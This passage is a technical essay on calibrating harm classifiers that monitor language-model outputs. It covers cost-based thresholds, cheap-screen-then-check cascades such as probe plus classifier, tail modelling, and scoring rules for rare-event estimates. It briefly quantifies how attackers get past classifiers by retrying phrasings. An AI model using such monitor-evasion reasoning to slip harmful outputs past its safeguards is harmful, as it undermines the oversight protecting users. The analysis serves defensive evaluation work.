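The same reasoning supports separate thresholds for separate kinds of harm. In the earlier example, a category with a cost ratio of 10,000 would have a threshold of 2.58, and one with a ratio of 100 would have a threshold of 3.73. The bank can read the size of a payment from the transaction, but a developer has to estimate how much damage a text would do. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) summarises Elkan's work with Bianca Zadrozny on such problems, where the decision-maker must estimate both the probability and the cost for each new case.

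Developers already treat groups of users differently, which can reflect differences in costs, base rates or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more cautious refusal boundary for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, and stricter limits in some areas for users under 18. Anthropic offers the same model weights to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to everyone else as Claude Fable 5, which has additional safeguards. The security company NeuralTrust reports that vetted security professionals can have some of Opus 5's blocks lifted. False alarms are more costly for vetted users and harmful intent is probably rarer among them, and both are reasons for a higher threshold. If high-risk users produce harmful outputs at 100 times the usual rate, the threshold for a cost ratio of 100 drops from 3.73 to 2.58.

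Adding up the harm from individual misses can also be misleading. For biological weapons, OpenAI is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. If a project required ten harmful answers and each had an independent 39% chance of getting through, all ten would get through in fewer than one in 10,000 projects. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model of sequential steps, but call it illustrative. The independence assumption is weak, because a phrasing that gets past the classifier once will probably do so again. An attacker can also keep trying. Even at a miss rate of 8%, someone who needs only one answer and makes 30 independent attempts will succeed about nine times out of ten.

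### A cheap screen before a costlier check

With a second, more accurate check available, the developer has three choices for each output: let it through, flag it, or pay for the check. Measure all costs in false alarms, and let k be the cost of the check, D its detection rate and F its false-alarm rate. If the check's errors are independent of the first score within each class, the expected costs for an output with probability of harm p are:

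- letting it through: p · R
- flagging it: 1 − p
- checking it: k + p · (1 − D) · R + (1 − p) · F

Checking has the lowest expected cost when p lies between (k + F)/(D · R + F) and (1 − F − k)/(1 − F + (1 − D) · R). This gives two thresholds on the first score instead of one.

In the example with a cost ratio of 10,000, suppose the check catches 90% of harmful outputs, wrongly flags 1% of benign ones and costs a thousandth as much as a false alarm. The single threshold of 2.58 becomes a band from 1.47 to 3.15, and the outputs that score inside it, about 7% of traffic, go to the check. False alarms fall from 50,000 to about 15,000 and misses fall from 8 to between 2 and 3, which cuts the total cost by two thirds. If the check costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, as a human review might, the band shrinks to about 2% of traffic.

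Kramár and colleagues built this kind of band. They use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and a prompted language model's classification otherwise. The combination used Gemini 2.5 Flash for fewer than 10% of prompts and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the computing cost, although the error bars were wide.

In Anthropic's final system, the probe has only one threshold. Exchanges that score above it go to a second classifier, and a weighted average of the two logits determines whether the system refuses. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so roughly 1% of escalated exchanges were refused. The whole system needed about one fortieth of the computing power required to run a single large classifier on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an OpenAI system in which the first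 stage only detects the topic, such as biology, and the second assesses harm.

The gain depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If both misclassify the same odd texts, the second check adds computation but little benefit. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and an external classifier ranked recorded attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did. This favours pairing a probe with an external classifier, but the finding doesn't cover the benign texts that cause false alarms.

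A lightweight first stage also reduces the compute needed to certify a strict false-alarm budget. Certifying a budget of 1 in 100,000 requires 299,572 benign outputs, but at Anthropic's escalation rate only about 16,500 of them would need the more compute-intensive second-stage classifier.

Misses are harder to measure, because the second stage never receives harmful outputs that score below the first threshold. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set that threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. In the worked example, the first threshold of 1.47 misses 0.6% of harmful outputs, so a sample of 50 harmful outputs would usually contain no misses. The first stage therefore moves the critical threshold even further into the lower tail of the harmful scores.

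## Choosing a tail model by the cost of its errors

The consequences of errors also matter when a developer chooses the tail model itself. Two models can fit the observed scores equally well, yet beyond those scores one can underestimate the probability of a harmful event while the other overestimates it. If an underestimate does more damage than an overestimate, the developer needs a measure of error that reflects this, because the usual measures of fit penalise overestimates more.

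### Why overall fit rewards the body

A developer who picks the model with the highest log-likelihood may accept a large error in the tail in exchange for a slightly better fit to the rest of the scores. Log-likelihood, the most common measure of fit, is the sum of the logs of the fitted density at every observed score. Suppose a fitted curve is right everywhere except above one high threshold, where it gives a probability of 1 in a million instead of the correct 1 in 100,000. This tenfold error lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.000014 per output. Misplacing the centre of a normal curve by a hundredth of a standard deviation lowers it by 0.00005, over three times as much.

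A likelihood comparison would need about 1.1 million outputs to separate the flawed curve from the correct one by two standard errors. About 11 of those outputs would score above the threshold, where the flawed curve predicts one, so counting them would reveal the error just as well. Kullback-Leibler loss is therefore barely sensitive to a tenfold error, although it does detect the collapse of a kernel tail.

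Log-likelihood also penalizes overestimates and underestimates unequally. For an event with a small probability q, the penalty per output is about 1.4q for a tenfold underestimate and about 6.7q for a tenfold overestimate. Squared error is more unequal, penalizing the overestimate 100 times as much as the underestimate. It also gives little penalty for errors on very rare events. Wu and Hilton point out that if the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared error is extremely small.

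### Proper scoring rules and the tail index

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. Let S(F, G) be the average penalty when the forecast is the distribution F and the outcomes come from G. The rule is proper if S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F, so no forecast has a lower average penalty than the true distribution G. It is strictly proper if only F = G reaches this minimum.

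Weighted scoring rules concentrate on one region. The continuous ranked probability score, for example, compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F(x) with a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value y. A weight w(x) can restrict the comparison to high values:

∫ w(x) · (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

Here 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. If w is 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it, errors in the body of the distribution no longer count. The rule stays proper because outputs below the cut-off still enter the average. Scoring the forecast only on the extreme outputs would not be proper, because the best forecast would then be that every output is extreme.

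Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no choice of weight solves the problem. A property of a distribution is elicitable if some scoring rule makes its true value the unique best report. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but the tail index ξ of a heavy tail is not, because a mixture takes the largest ξ among its components. If a share of outputs comes from a distribution with ξ = 0.5 and the rest from one with ξ = 0.2, the mixture has ξ = 0.5 however small that share is.

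Suppose a scoring rule could elicit ξ. Reporting 0.2 would then have the lower average penalty when λ is 0, and reporting 0.5 would have the lower one when λ is 1. Each report's average penalty is linear in λ, so the two penalties must be equal at some λ between 0 and 1. But the true index of the mixture at that λ is 0.5, so reporting 0.5 should have a strictly lower average penalty there. This contradiction means that no scoring rule can elicit ξ.

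Asking for the whole fitted distribution instead of ξ doesn't help. A forecast can mix the true distribution with a small share λ of a distribution with a much heavier tail. Its density is then at least 1 − λ times the true density everywhere, so its average log penalty exceeds the minimum by at most −log(1 − λ). If λ is one in a million, the excess is at most about one in a million, even though the tail index is badly wrong. Brehmer and Strokorb prove the same kind of result for every proper scoring rule with finite average penalties. Their construction in effect adds a hidden mode to the forecast instead of the traffic.

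*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends the theorem and finds no gain in using proper scoring rules to judge tail behaviour. That conclusion holds for the limiting shape of a tail, which developers rarely need to know. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that the tail index is mostly a tool for extrapolating to something more useful, such as a high quantile, which is elicitable. For a harm classifier, developers need the threshold that keeps false alarms within a set limit, or the probability of exceeding a given threshold. They can judge models on that number and ignore whether ξ is right. Data are still scarce, however, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats a warning that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable scoring rule.

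### A loss with adjustable asymmetry

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a way to judge estimates of one small probability at a time. They wanted a loss that treats relative errors alike at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, stays finite when the estimate is zero, and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is. For a true probability q and an estimate p, their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

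B(q, p) = ∫ (from t = q to p) (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The integral runs from the truth to the estimate. At each point it adds the distance from the truth, multiplied by the weight (t + ε)^(−α). This weight is largest near zero, so the loss penalises underestimates heavily, and a higher α increases the penalty. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at t = 0. Before averaging over events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α−2), so that a tenfold error gives about the same loss however rare the event is. An optional extra factor, q^(−γ), gives the rarest events more influence.

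With α = 2 and ε = 0, the integral becomes

B(q, p) = q/p − log(q/p) − 1

This is the Itakura-Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton had used because it is proper and depends only on the ratio of truth to estimate. For a tenfold underestimate, q/p is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. For a tenfold overestimate, q/p is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. Other values of α give other familiar losses:

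| α | Equivalent loss | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error (halved) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log-likelihood, for rare events | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | None in common use | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | None in common use | 40.5 | 0.4 |

The two errors count equally at α = 1.5, or almost equally when ε is small but positive. Log-likelihood and Itakura-Saito loss penalize the two errors in opposite ways, so a developer who fits a model with one and evaluates it with the other reverses which error is penalized more.

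Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons, 1.7 to 2.2 for product safety and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. The top of that last range is hard to defend, because α = 6 penalises a tenfold underestimate about 350,000 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, so one bad underestimate can determine the whole average. Parulekar and Liu also explain how to derive α from a stated penalty ratio. Penalising a tenfold underestimate 9 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate requires an α of about 2.2. With that α, the ratio is only about 2 for twofold errors but about 92 for hundredfold ones, so a user has to decide which size of error matters.

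### How the loss reversed a ranking

Parulekar and Liu tested the loss on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with 256 rare tokens for each combination of three small transformers and eight input distributions. They compared their own estimator with Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers and Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

The new estimator applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations instead of its inputs. It fits a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and samples 2,000 activations from it. It defines the levels by the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, and keeps about the top 40% of activations at each level.

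The average losses, where lower is better, were:

| Estimator | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 860 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

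When overestimates and underestimates are about equally harmful, activation splitting has a lower loss than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two models and about the same loss on the third. One input distribution, random hexadecimal characters, causes the tie. Over the other seven distributions, activation splitting has an average loss of 19 on the two-layer model, compared with 52 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. When underestimates are more harmful, Quadratic Logit Decomposition has the lower loss on all three models. The ranking also reverses between the older measures, with activation splitting better on squared error in the logarithm and Quadratic Logit Decomposition better on Itakura-Saito loss.

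Quadratic Logit Decomposition performs best at α = 2 because it usually overestimates. An estimate that is m times too high gives a loss of only about log m, whereas one that is m times too low gives a loss of about m. But this bias isn't deliberate or adjustable, and it grows as events become rarer. It is also unreliable. For probabilities of at least one in a billion, an overestimate gives a loss of at most about 20 at α = 2. The method's average loss on hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model was 14,600, so some of its estimates there must have been far too low.

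The importance samplers ranked last in Parulekar and Liu's comparison, although Wu and Hilton had found them the most accurate. They often returned zero, and with the ε used at α = 2, a zero estimate for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 gives a loss of about 30 million. Parulekar and Liu left out Wu and Hilton's correction fitted to known probabilities, which removes zeros and can cancel a steady bias. They also fixed a bug in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved that method's results.

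In a follow-up experiment with 12 hexadecimal target tokens, the estimates depended heavily on the assumed tail. With a normal distribution, 92% of the splitting estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The figure was 8% for Student's t with five degrees of freedom, the setting in the main experiment, and zero with three degrees of freedom, which gives a heavier tail. Repeating a run would not have revealed the problem, because five runs on the same token typically agreed to within about 25%, while the errors varied between tokens by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000.

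The reference probabilities are noisy too. They come from 4.3 billion inputs, so a one-in-a-billion event occurred only about four times, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the events that occurred least often, activation splitting no longer consistently performed best at α = 1.5. For events with at least 2,000 occurrences, Quadratic Logit Decomposition was clearly better on the two larger models. So activation splitting mainly helps with the rarest events, and it takes 300 to 400 times as long to run.

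The benchmark is so artificial that its results are weak evidence about harmful answers from a deployed chatbot. But the reversal is not limited to this benchmark, because it follows from how the losses are calculated whenever one estimator overestimates and another sometimes greatly underestimates.

### Honest estimates and cautious ones

Some statisticians would leave costs out of the estimates and account for them only in the decision. Winkler, Smith and Fryback took this view of zero counts. The threshold formula already includes the cost ratio, so a developer who also inflates the risk counts the cost twice. In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 10,000, overestimating the base rate tenfold lowers the threshold from 2.58 to 2. Misses fall from about 8 to 2, but false alarms rise from 50,000 to about 228,000. Each miss avoided adds about 33,000 false alarms, although the developer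 had judged a miss to be only as bad as 10,000.

The argument for building caution into the estimate is that people often act on a number before anyone applies a cost ratio to it. Jones and colleagues warn that underestimates give developers "a false sense of security", and they report how often and by how much each method underestimates. But they don't recommend overestimating, and they treat their own method's 34% rate of underestimation as a bias to reduce, since an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. Hidden modes are a better reason for caution. They can only make an estimate too low, so estimates that look balanced on the test data are probably biased low.

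With simple costs, both sides can agree on one number. Suppose an estimate costs c_under for each unit by which it falls short of the true risk, and c_over for each unit by which it exceeds it. Raising the estimate slightly saves c_under if the true risk is higher and costs c_over if it is lower. At the best report r these balance:

c_under · P(risk > r) = c_over · P(risk < r)

and therefore

P(risk < r) = c_under / (c_under + c_over).

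If an underestimate is 9 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, the best single estimate to report is the 90th percentile of the developer's uncertainty. The percentile is the same if errors are measured in the logarithm of the risk, which is often more natural for rare events. This estimate is cautious, but it is also an honest report of the developer's 90th percentile.

The classifier caught 50 of 50 harmful outputs. If every miss rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of its miss rate is 1.3% when underestimates and overestimates are equally bad, 4.4% when underestimates are 9 times as bad, and 8.6% when they are 99 times as bad. When they are 19 times as bad, the best estimate is 5.7%, almost the same as the usual 95% upper bound of 5.8%. Anyone who reports that bound as an estimate is therefore acting as if an underestimate were about 19 times as bad as an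 overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu's loss can also favour a cautious report when the forecaster is uncertain about q. They argue that multiplying by q^(α−2) gives no incentive to misstate an estimate, because the total loss is still lowest when every estimate equals the truth. That is correct for a forecaster who knows q. For an uncertain forecaster, the report with the lowest expected loss (ignoring ε and γ) is the average of q^(α−1) divided by the average of q^(α−2), taken over the possible values of q. If the uncertainty about log q is normal, this is the median of q at α = 1.5, the mean at α = 2 and higher than the mean for larger α. With a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the mean is at about the 88th percentile, so α = 2 leads to the same report as a linear loss that weights underestimates 7 times as heavily as overestimates.

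### A team with its own threshold and a regulator with one number

A team that sets its own threshold needs the mean of its estimated distribution for the base rate, because the expected loss from a threshold is linear in the base rate. If the median is 1 in 100,000 and the standard deviation is again a factor of ten, the mean is 14 in 100,000 and the 90th percentile is 19 in 100,000. Using the 90th percentile by mistake would do little harm here, but using the median, which many people would call their best guess, would understate the base rate by a factor of 14.

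Suppose a regulator judges each model by a single number and allows at most 1 harmful output in 100,000 (10 in a million). Two developers both have a median estimate of 3 in a million, so both would pass if judged by the median. One has tested heavily and knows the rate to within a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation), and the other only to within a factor of ten. Their 90th percentiles are 5 and 57 in a million, so only the well-tested model would pass on that measure, and the other developer could improve its figure by testing more. The regulator could instead lower the limit on medians, but that would penalise both developers equally. A single number for a regulator should therefore include the uncertainty, and the regulator should choose the percentile, because a developer would benefit from a low one.

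Cautious estimates that aren't labelled as cautious can compound into a figure more cautious than anyone intended. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent quantities, each lognormally distributed with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and three teams each pass on a 90th percentile. The product of those percentiles is about 7,000 times the median, while the true 90th percentile of the product is only 166 times the median. The final figure is therefore at the 98.7th percentile, which would be right only if underestimates were about 75 times as bad as overestimates. The teams can avoid this by passing on their full distributions and choosing a percentile only at the last step.

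The same applies to a biased estimator. Activation splitting with an explicit margin might beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition even at α = 2, but Parulekar and Liu compared only the raw estimates. The margin would have to be large. Reaching the 90th percentile takes a factor of about 19 if errors vary by one order of magnitude between tokens, and about 7,000 if they vary by three.

### Which way each approach tends to err

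The five approaches have fairly predictable biases when they estimate the probability of a rare event:

| Approach | Usual error | When it errs the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, observed share | Too low, because the count is usually zero | One chance event in a small sample |
| Counting, upper bound | Too high by design | At most 5% of samples, for a 95% bound |
| Smoothing | Far too low beyond the data with a normal kernel | Heavy-tailed kernels and some adaptive bandwidths |
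| One family for all scores | Too low if the family's tail is too light, as with a normal curve on logistic scores | A family whose tail is too heavy |
| Tail only | Slightly too high for the straight-line forecast on similar queries | Mixed real prompts, or a negative ξ that rules out higher scores |
| Sampling more harmful outputs | Too low when the proposal misses a kind of harm | Rare runs in which one output has a huge weight |

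The observed share is unbiased, but it can be far from the true rate in a single test. If the expected count is 0.1, the estimate is zero 90% of the time and at least ten times too high otherwise.

Overestimating a tail is the cautious error for harmful scores but not for benign ones. A developer who overestimates how often harmful outputs score low will lower the threshold and catch more of them. Overestimating how often benign outputs score high leads the developer to raise the threshold to stay within the false-alarm budget, so the classifier misses more harmful outputs. In the example with benign scores centred on 0 and harmful scores on 4, the correct threshold for a budget of 1 in 100,000 is 4.26, at which the classifier misses 60% of harmful outputs. A developer who fits a logistic curve to the same benign scores would set the threshold at 6.35 and miss 99%.
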